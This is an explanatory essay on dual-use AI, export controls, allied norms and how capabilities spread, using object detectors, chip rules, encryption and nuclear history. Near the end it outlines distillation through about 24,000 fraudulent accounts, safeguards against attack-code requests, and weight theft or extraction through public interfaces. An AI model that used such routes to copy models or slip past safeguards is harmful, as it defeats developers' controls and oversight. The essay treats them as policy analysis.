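# Why the spread of dual-use AI limits export controls and norms, and how allies align their norms anyway

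## Dual-use AI, export controls and norms: the basics

A dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. Governments try to keep such technologies away from rivals through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people. The United States and several of its allies now apply these controls to artificial intelligence, above all to the chips that AI systems run on. They have also tried to agree on norms for military AI, meaning shared expectations of how states should behave, whether or not these are law. Diffusion complicates both efforts, because it spreads a capability from those who had it first to others, by purchase, copying, theft or independent development.

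### One detector, two uses

US law defines dual use so broadly that it covers many ordinary goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, defines a dual-use item in *Part 730* of its export rules as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorism or mass-destruction ones. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, gives the example of ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertilizer and bomb-makers mix with fuel. Factories in many countries make it, so a strict US control would burden farmers without keeping it from anyone determined to get it. Regulators therefore have to weigh the likelihood of misuse against an item's commercial value and its availability elsewhere.

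AI software raises the same problem in a sharper form. One example is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of vision models that find objects in a picture and draw a box around each. In *YOLOv11-Litchi*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) adapted one to find litchi fruit in drone photographs of orchards near Guangzhou, starting from 432 usable pictures. Their model handles about 57 frames a second and takes up 6.35 megabytes, roughly as much as a song. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of the same generation on 1,700 drone images labelled for tanks, artillery, soldiers and four other military classes. Each training run took about an hour on a single modest chip in the cloud. The two models differ mainly in the pictures used to train them.

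The tank-finder is not a finished weapon component. Shuvo and colleagues made their night-vision and thermal images by recolouring ordinary photographs, and even so their model scored only 0.60 to 0.70 on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports a tougher test by European defence companies and research institutes. They ran public detectors on new footage from military sites in France and Norway that no public model could have seen in training. The models only had to spot a "vehicle", not tell a tank from a van, but the best still reached an average precision of just under 30%. Extra training on civilian drone footage helped with views from the air, but small objects remained hard to detect. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that military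 training images remain crucial. Good images of the right targets are scarcer than the software, which anyone can get.

Redmon and Farhadi (2018) ended *YOLOv3*, their technical report on an object detector, by asking what people would do with such detectors, and noted that the military heavily funded vision research (a footnote disclosed money from the US Office of Naval Research). Two years later Joseph Redmon, YOLO's inventor, gave up computer vision research over "military applications and privacy concerns", according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). The code had been online from the start, and he had no way to withdraw it. His leaving made no visible difference to the supply of detectors. Other developers released YOLOv5 that same year, and by September 2026 *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision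 Agriculture* (2026) was comparing versions of YOLO26 on seven public sets of farm images.

### The layers a government might control

Building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, takes a long chain of inputs, whereas a small detector needs very little. A government can try to apply a control at any link in that chain. Much of the chain supplies compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models.

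| Layer | What it is | How easily others can copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | The machines that make advanced chips | Very hard: a handful of firms build the best machines, and a newcomer needs years of engineering to match one. |
| Chips | The processors that do the computing | Hard to manufacture without that equipment, though easy to carry across a border. |
| Rented compute | Time on somebody else's chips, sold over the internet | There is nothing to copy, but a customer can use it from almost anywhere. |
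| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained AI model | Trivial once the file is out: whoever holds it can run the model and pass it on. |
| Access to a running model | Use of a model whose owner keeps the weights | The owner can cut users off, but users can train another model on the answers they collected (distillation). |
| Published knowledge | Papers, code and training methods | Free and instant, and nobody can withdraw it. |
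| Skilled people | Engineers who know how to build all this | Slow to train, though an engineer who moves takes the know-how along. |

Customs officers can inspect physical goods, but not files sent electronically. AI algorithms, data and models almost always travel as "intangible transfers", according to Kolja Brockmann's guide to how export controls apply to AI, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). National authorities see few of these transfers, so they depend on investigations and specialised audits, and use digital forensics to prove a violation. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

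A thief does not always need to take a large file. As Cremean points out, a few lines of code can contain a mathematical idea that makes a model much better, and such lines are easy to steal. Open-weight models require no theft, because anyone can download their weights. This helps explain why American controls have mostly applied to hardware, although a June 2026 order on models made by the US company Anthropic was an exception.

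Rented compute falls between the physical layers and the rest, because the chip stays in place while customers elsewhere use it. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a new Commerce Department rule puts more scrutiny on chip sales to third-party data centres abroad. The rule did not take effect until 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

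US export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export". Showing source code to a foreign colleague in a California office can count.

### How an export control works

The American system matters most for AI chips, and its logic is typical. An exporter works through a series of checks, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a reexport?* sets out for companies abroad.

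1. **The item.** Listed items appear on a control list, each with a classification number, a technical description and the reasons for control. Items under the rules but off the list fall into a residual class called EAR99, which takes in many everyday consumer and industrial goods.
2. **The destination.** The exporter compares the reasons for control with a chart of countries. The same item may need a licence for one country and none for another.
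3. **The end user and end use.** The end user is whoever will finally have the item. Certain named persons, and anyone the exporter knows to be involved in weapons proliferation, can trigger a licence requirement even for goods that are not on the list. Lawyers call these catch-all controls.
4. **The licence.** If the exporter needs one and no exception applies, it sends the government an application, and officials decide.

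Officials decide licence applications under a licence policy, which often matters more than the licence requirement itself. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and consider the particular chip, buyer and safeguards. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but kept the licence requirement. Applicants have to show, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's shipments to US customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before they are exported. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, so a presumption of denial evidently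 works partly by discouraging companies from applying.

The controls also apply after an item leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, so a dealer in a third country who sends American chips onward may need a licence from Washington. The January 2026 change did not extend to such dealers, so applications to send H200-class chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. Foreign-made goods can also fall under the rules, generally when controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of their value (a tenth for goods bound for countries that Washington designates as supporters of terrorism), or when they were made with certain American technology.

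This approach suits a chip, which has a measurable performance and a shipping address, much better than it suits a vision model. Unlisted software is usually controlled only if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technology only if it is "required" for that item's controlled performance. These tests come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral export control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and SIPRI's guide explains how they apply to AI. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that in most cases it fails the "required" test, even when the finished model would be controlled. Training data is a better guide to purpose, since somebody had to choose and label it. By that reasoning, YOLO itself would usually escape control, while a private collection of tank photographs made for a missile's guidance system might not. But controls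 generally exempt anything in the public domain, and states differ in how strictly they interpret the tests.

### Four things a control might be for

People who say that export controls "work" or "fail" often have different aims in mind. At least four are worth keeping apart.

Denial means the rival never gets the capability. Some American advocates of AI controls have wanted something close to this. In a December 2024 article drawing on dozens of interviews, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI inside a small club of close US allies and leave out countries such as India and Saudi Arabia. Denial is much more demanding than the other aims, because one leaked set of weights or one successful independent effort can defeat it.

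A control can also aim at delay, measured by the lag between a capability's first appearance and a follower's matching it. Many supporters of controls would accept that goal; the Carnegie Endowment found that they regard preserving a lead as reason enough. How much a lead is worth depends on how fast AI will transform economies and armies, and much of the disagreement over controls is about that forecast. Somebody who expects sudden breakthroughs within a few years will consider almost any delay worthwhile, because whoever is ahead at the decisive moment may gain a great deal. If the technology instead takes decades to spread through society, a head start of several months seems a poor trade for lost sales and irritated partners.

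A more modest goal of export controls is to raise a rival's costs. The rival still gets the technology, perhaps even on time, but pays smugglers' prices or uses worse chips and spends more on electricity. The money and engineers it uses to get around a control are unavailable for other work. But this spending can also help the rival build its own industry. Opponents of broad controls told the Carnegie Endowment that American restrictions on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow, and they feared the same would happen with chips. Saudi Arabia, facing limits on its purchases of advanced American chips, had invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

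The last aim is bargaining leverage. A government can ask a buyer for concessions in return for a valuable export licence, such as better security at data centres or looser ties to a rival's suppliers. Leverage is hard to combine with denial, because officials can't win concessions with a licence they will never grant. It also lasts only while the buyer has no other supplier.

A control can fail to deny a rival a technology and still help preserve a lead over it. Suppose a rule stops nine restricted chips in ten from reaching a country. If the remaining tenth is enough to train a dangerous model, the rule has failed at denial, but it may have delayed the rival by a year and cost it a good deal of money. The January 2026 chip rule opens a legal route to China for powerful chips, so it would be a strange policy if the aim were denial. BIS explained the rule's conditions as a way to keep the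 destination's advanced computing from exceeding American capability or supply, which amounts to preserving a lead. US law also pushes officials towards this sort of comparison. Cremean explains that under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, regulators considering a control on an emerging technology must take account of the technology's development abroad, the control's effect on development at home, and how far the control would limit the technology's spread.

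### Norms

Export controls restrict who can obtain a technology, while norms influence how it is used. This difference matters most after the technology has spread. Export controls cannot keep a six-megabyte object detector from an army that wants one, but governments that all have the software can still agree, and keep to the agreement, that a human should confirm the target before a weapon guided by it fires. Denying chips to a hostile government constrains it whatever it believes, but a norm has little effect on a government that rejects it, or that accepts it in public and ignores it where nobody can look.

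In practice, export controls and norms depend on each other. An official deciding whether to refuse a licence needs some agreed idea of what counts as misuse. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, treaties and multilateral regimes supply one, and SIPRI's guide describes the resulting guidance on refusals as clear. Governments have discussed military AI for years without agreeing which uses are dangerous enough to need especially strict controls. Brockmann suggests that they state their positions more plainly and offers fully autonomous weapons as a candidate for such controls. Normative alignment is the process by which governments bring their stated rules and expectations for a technology into agreement. One practical reason for allies to pursue it is that an exporter refused a licence in one allied country will otherwise try another.

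Export controls and norms can both be used while a technology is spreading, but they are easier to use when few actors have it. Many layers of AI technology have already spread, some of them for free. What can export controls and norms each still achieve once this has happened?

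## Why a widely known technology is hard to contain

People who doubt that AI can be controlled often argue that once enough people know how any technology works, governments can slow its spread but cannot stop it. The best-known advocate of this view is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps even close down a technology. They see little precedent for it, arguing that almost every foundational technology since stone tools has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely.

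### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Once somebody has shown that a thing can be done, others know that the search is worth paying for and roughly where to look.
2. Anyone can copy the knowledge behind it at almost no cost.
3. Civilian customers want it too, so companies spend their own money on improving it and selling it widely.
4. Costs fall until many more states, firms and individuals can afford it.
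5. A control can therefore delay the spread of the technology but cannot contain it.

Civilian sales of a dual-use technology pay for research that lowers its cost, and the lower cost brings in more people who can copy and improve it. A government trying to contain the technology must also stop every possible supplier, year after year, because a single leak can undo its work.

Abiri (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri argues that because AI is dual-use software, any lead in it disappears within months, so a country that drops its safety rules to get ahead gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group critical of American chip controls, the debate over those controls is now less about whether they can contain China's AI than about how long they can delay it.

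The historical evidence in *The Coming Wave* is weaker than it looks, though, because it comes from a list of foundational technologies, and people call a technology foundational only if it has spread widely. A fair test would also include technologies that might have spread widely but did not, such as nuclear weapons.

### What a blueprint leaves out

Nuclear history supports the first premise. When the United States began work on an atomic bomb, nobody knew whether one was possible. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes how Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, went through three scientific committees before asking President Roosevelt to approve a full-scale effort. After Hiroshima, governments knew that such a weapon could work.

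The second premise is harder to defend. Documents are easy to copy, but some of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have not written down and perhaps cannot, like the ability to ride a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that bomb design depends heavily on such knowledge. They argued that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted it back would largely have to reinvent it.

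MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence is the Soviet bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, they describe how Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They had some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full support, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Missing skills do not account for all of that time, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war.

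An American case comes closer to isolating the effect of skill. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written. Their first two tests failed, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device. But as Dennis notes, they were trying new designs and materials, so this was not a pure test of copying either.

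A later experiment at Livermore suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, but they did not have to machine plutonium or make the explosive charges fire together, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in that kind of work.

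Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. This delay fits well with the fifth step of the containment argument.

Tacit knowledge also becomes less of a barrier as people build it into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. AI developers do something similar very quickly when they train a model, because the finished weights put the result of their skills in a file. Few teams have the skills to train a frontier model, so tacit knowledge still makes it harder to build a rival. But it does almost nothing to stop people copying an existing model, because somebody who downloads the weights needs hardly any of those skills.

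### Battleships and stealth fighters

Some scholars think that copying the best weapons has become harder over the past century, despite the internet and cyber espionage. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares Imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Imitators gain on innovators when they can build the necessary industry fairly easily and the innovator's know-how reaches them. Both conditions were common before the First World War. In 1905 most of the Japanese navy's ships were British-made, and by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

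Gilli and Gilli attribute the change to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. The number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts, because parts can interfere with each other. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs, and one with 300,000 parts has 45 billion. Most of those pairs never touch, but engineers still have to find the ones that cause faults.

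Stolen plans help less than people suppose. Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line War on the Rocks later printed. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli explained that stolen plans may be out of date or leave out how the parts fit together. He added that China had spent more than $20 billion on jet engines in a decade, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

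There are two good objections to this. First, The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that governments impose export controls because technical barriers alone are not enough. Second, China was trying to copy the F-22 while those controls were in force, so complexity can't fully explain its slow progress.

The other objection is that a follower may not need to copy the leader's technology. In the same 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away, partly because reliable drones were so hard to build and operate. Three years later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and both armies used cheap drones in enormous numbers. Most were much simpler than the American aircraft at the center of the earlier debate, and many were made from civilian parts, but they were good enough to be useful in combat.

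An AI model is easier to copy than a jet engine, because a copied file of weights runs exactly as the original does and there are no turbine blades to cast. The difficulty comes in fitting the model into a weapon and making it work with a camera, a radio link and a battery while the enemy is jamming the signal.

### Who pays, and who can use it

Civilian demand for AI is enormous, so the third premise is hard to dispute for the general technology. It is less convincing for military uses. Armies got *YOLO* and its successors for free because civilians wanted object detectors, but no civilian market produces good pictures of tanks. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) extends the point from data to institutions, arguing that commercial AI does well in institutional conditions that may be missing in war, where complexity and uncertainty have frustrated ambitious automation since the Cold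 War.

The fourth premise, that costs fall, does not hold for every technology. Suleyman (2023) acknowledges in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* that fighter jets have not become cheaper the way transistors have. In AI, the premise holds for matching an older model, which gets cheaper, but not for building a leading one, which costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

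According to the adoption-capacity theory in Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), a state or armed group takes up a military innovation if it can both afford it and make the necessary changes to its recruitment, training and operations. Expensive innovations such as aircraft carriers favour rich states, while those that require extensive reorganisation can favour smaller, nimbler groups because large bureaucracies find it hard to change. Horowitz's cases include suicide bombing, which many groups never adopted even though it costs little. However, organisational capacity is difficult to measure, and Gilli and Gilli dispute how Horowitz measured it in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*.

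On this theory, AI could spread quickly. An army can download an object detector in minutes but may then take years to decide who sees the drone pictures and who may order a strike. A small force with few established habits might make those decisions sooner than a rich country does, even if the rich country has better models.

Diffusion can also mean the spread of a technology within one country's economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends mainly on this kind of diffusion and much less on inventing something first. In his account, the United States overtook its rivals in the late nineteenth century less by making scientific breakthroughs than by training many ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread new machinery through its factories.

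If Ding is right, obtaining a frontier model helps a rival less than participants in the containment debate assume, and a lead of a few months also matters less. The Internet Governance Project cites his thesis as a reason to drop chip controls. But the thesis could also support keeping them, because using AI throughout an economy takes a great deal of computing, and a country short of chips can run only a limited number of copies of a model, even one it downloaded legally.

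### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. The United States long treated encryption software as a munition for export purposes. By the early 1990s, all four premises of the containment argument held for encryption. Academics had published the central ideas in the 1970s. The programs were short enough to copy onto a floppy disk. They ran on ordinary personal computers, which were getting cheaper every year. Banks and the first online shops wanted to use them.

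In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges in 1996. By then MIT Press had published the source code as a book, and the export rules did not stop printed books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and turned them back into working software.

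The US government generally let companies export mass-market encryption only with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez decrypted a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser this way in eight days, mostly on about 120 workstations. The version sold in the United States used 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values. Foreign customers who wanted strong encryption could buy it elsewhere. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

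American officials tried to tie encryption to a physical object. The Clipper chip, which the government announced in 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls while giving officials access to a copy of each key. Hardly anyone bought it, since software could encrypt calls without giving officials a key.

In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review, and it lifted controls on most published source code. The old rules had kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade, which probably helped American intelligence agencies. But the weak keys made to comply with those rules stayed in internet software for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still make many websites use them.

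### Nuclear weapons

In the 1960s many people in Washington expected the bomb to spread widely too. President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have it by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, although dozens could have, according to Vermeer's RAND Corporation report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

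A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which, unlike software, can't be downloaded. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon. Producing even these amounts requires a large industrial effort. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on the two sites that made the material and about 4% on Los Alamos, which designed the bombs.

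Plants like these are hard to hide. Even South Africa's small, secret nuclear weapons programme was well known to American intelligence, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. Governments could therefore base their controls on things that inspectors can count. They created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and in 1974 the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate limits on their sales.

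Scarcity only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that could have built them chose not to, for reasons that include the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the protection of a nuclear-armed ally and fear of the consequences. Detecting a weapons programme does not always stop it either, since South Africa finished its weapons while American intelligence was monitoring the programme.

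Fissile material also stayed scarce only as long as few people knew how to make it. Dennis cites news reports that A.Q. Khan acquired enrichment know-how at the European company Urenco and used it in Pakistan's programme. Civilian demand also contributed to the spread. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, an American initiative to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, probably accelerated proliferation but also produced much of today's system for preventing it.

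### Where AI falls between the two

The two cases differ in too many ways to prove that any one variable decided the outcome. Encryption, unlike the bomb, had a vast civilian market. It also protects people, so the case for restricting it was always weaker. But the scarce physical input explains more than the other differences do, because so many of the other tools depend on it. Inspection, for example, works for uranium because inspectors can weigh it, but nobody could have counted the copies of PGP. Vermeer, who also studied the internet and genetic engineering, finds that effective control systems tend to focus on physical assets, and that rules for non-physical ones are often necessary but not enough.

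AI has layers of both kinds.

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Nuclear weapons | AI code, papers and weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a new user needs | A program and an ordinary computer | Kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium | A file, plus anything from a laptop to racks of chips | Chips from a few highly specialised factories |
| Civilian demand | Very large | None for bombs, some for reactors | Very large | Very large |
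| What an inspector can look for | Almost nothing | Plants and material | Almost nothing once the file is public | Factories, shipments and large data centres |

Suleyman similarly argues that technologies become harder to contain as they move from atoms to bits. He lists silicon chips among the exceptions, at least in the near term, because making them takes such specialised and concentrated materials, machines and knowledge. Computing power is also concentrated, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing used for frontier AI at about 90%. This concentration gives the two countries considerable control over everyone else, but much less over each other.

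Chips are still a weaker point of control than uranium. Companies around the world have legitimate reasons to buy them in large numbers, so any control has to sort good customers from bad ones. AI developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance out of less computing, whereas physics sets a rough minimum for the material in a bomb.

AI models and nuclear bombs differ most after they are produced. Each new bomb uses up its own kilograms of fissile material, while a developer can train one model after another on the same chips. Each finished model is a file that can be sent over a network. Once its weights are public, it is about as hard to contain as the encryption software PGP was.

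Large models need chips to run as well as to train. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. Even at half a byte each, these fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, several times what a single AI chip holds. Anyone can download the model, but offering it to a whole army or civil service takes racks of expensive hardware, and chip controls can still limit how many racks a country has. An object detector with a file the size of a song runs on almost any device, so chip controls cannot keep it from anyone.

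## How AI capabilities reach followers

A developer that is behind in AI can build a missing capability itself or copy it from somebody else. Building gets cheaper every year as chips and training methods improve, but copying is usually faster. Followers read the leaders' papers, hire their engineers, download models with public weights, and train their own models on the answers of private ones. Some may also try to steal the private models' weights.

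### Cheaper training

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown analyzed how falling training costs affect leaders and followers. They treat training as two conversions. Hardware converts money into computing operations, and algorithms convert those operations into model performance. Performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money invested, f_h is the conversion by hardware and f_a is the conversion by algorithms. Both conversions improve over time.

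In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model that could label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Better chips and better algorithms roughly account for the drop. Chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and every nine months better algorithms halved the number of operations needed. Over four years, that is a fourfold gain from chips and a fortyfold gain from algorithms, which together would cut $1,000 to about $6.

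Falling training costs have two effects, according to Pilz and colleagues. Under the access effect, a given capability costs less, so more actors can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model, so whoever has the largest budget reaches the next capability first. A capability can therefore spread to everyone while the leader stays ahead. For example, if a big AI company, a mid-sized firm and a hobbyist each keep the same budget, the AI company will be the first to train a model that can find flaws in software. Later the firm can afford to train one too, and eventually so can the hobbyist, but by then the AI company has a much better model.

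Followers catch up with leaders when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left leaders almost no room to improve. Where there is no ceiling, leaders often pull further ahead because their budgets grow faster than everyone else's. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023.

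### A simple model of the lag

A short formula shows how much time a shortage of compute might cost a follower. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that the follower always has a fraction f of the leader's compute, that both sides' compute grows g-fold a year, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls r-fold a year. Each side's effective compute then grows by a factor of g × r every year. The follower reaches the leader's old level once this growth has made up for the factor 1/f by which it trails, so:

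lag = ln(1/f) / ln(g × r)

A reasonable stand-in for g is 2.5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure measures new capacity worldwide rather than one developer's compute. The value used for r, 3, is an assumption, a little above the 2.5-fold yearly gain that the image-recognition trend implies.

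| Follower's share of the leader's compute (f) | Lag in years | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 2.29 | 27 |

A control that cuts f from 0.3 to 0.1 takes away two-thirds of the follower's compute and adds about half a year to its lag. Each further halving adds only four months. The formula assumes that the follower's compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's. If a control slows that growth, f shrinks every year and the lag keeps getting longer.

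The model leaves out data, engineering skill and the leader's secret methods, all of which could lengthen the lag. Its most important omission is copying, which shortens the lag. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With those shares, f is about 0.14 and the model predicts a lag of roughly a year, but most estimates put the best Chinese open-weight models only three to seven months behind. The comparison is crude, because each country's chips are divided among many companies and many of the chips serve customers instead of training models. Still, copying is an obvious possible explanation for part of the difference.

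### Papers and people

When one developer publishes an efficiency gain, every other developer can use it without funding the research. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, published a change to the way a model's layers pass information to one another. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a model with this change matched a standard one in Moonshot's experiments while using 20% less training compute. At the growth rates in the formula, such a saving is worth about six weeks of progress to a developer that keeps it secret, but Moonshot made it available to everyone, including its American competitors.

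Leading American developers now publish much less about how they build their models. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observed at the time that efficiency gains were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. An engineer who moves can't legally take the code along, but remembers which ideas worked. Knowing which ideas failed may be just as valuable, since papers seldom report failed experiments and the new employer would otherwise have to repeat them. Nobody has a good measure of how much this movement of staff contributes to followers' capabilities.

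### Open weights

The formula does not limit a country that downloads models instead of training its own. With a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute, such a country would need more than four and a half years to build what the leader has today, but it can instead wait some months and download an open-weight model of the same standard. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states keep open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to foreign models, though they warn that this is more politically exposed than people assume.

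A shortage of chips can slow an AI developer down and also give it a reason to release its model's weights publicly, even if the model was expensive to build. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines.

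Running a given level of capability also takes less hardware over time. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. A capability may therefore first appear in an open model that needs a rack of servers, and later in one that an individual can run at home.

### Distillation

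Distillation works even on models whose owners keep the weights private. The follower sends a large set of questions to the stronger model, saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts. Both methods save the follower much trial and error, because the leader has already worked out what a good answer looks like. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and the big American developers forbid it in their terms of service.

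In the most detailed accusation, published in February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such traffic is hard to tell from ordinary use. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and it took the complaint to a congressional committee a year later.

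DeepSeek has answered part of this. Its researchers told the reviewers of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They conceded that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's systems. Other critics replied that American laboratories had trained on millions of people's writing without asking. Anthropic also had an interest, since it supports chip controls and presented its findings as an argument for them.

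The number of exchanges does not show how much the followers gained, because 150,000 answers are a small part of what a modern model trains on, but well-chosen ones could still help with a particular skill. Distillation also works only for requests the stronger model will answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does so much worse at hacking than at other work. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what went into K3, but this explanation is plausible because American developers put safeguards on their public models to block requests for attack code, which leaves fewer such answers to copy.

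### Stolen weights and borrowed accounts

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model. A file the size of Kimi K3 takes about three hours to send over a fast office connection, so a laboratory that monitors its network has some chance of noticing the theft. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the files online.

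Attackers can already extract training data and parameters from a model through its public interface. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this makes guarding the weights pointless, but the best-known such attack on commercial models, also from 2024, recovered only a single layer of some small models, far short of a working copy of a large one.

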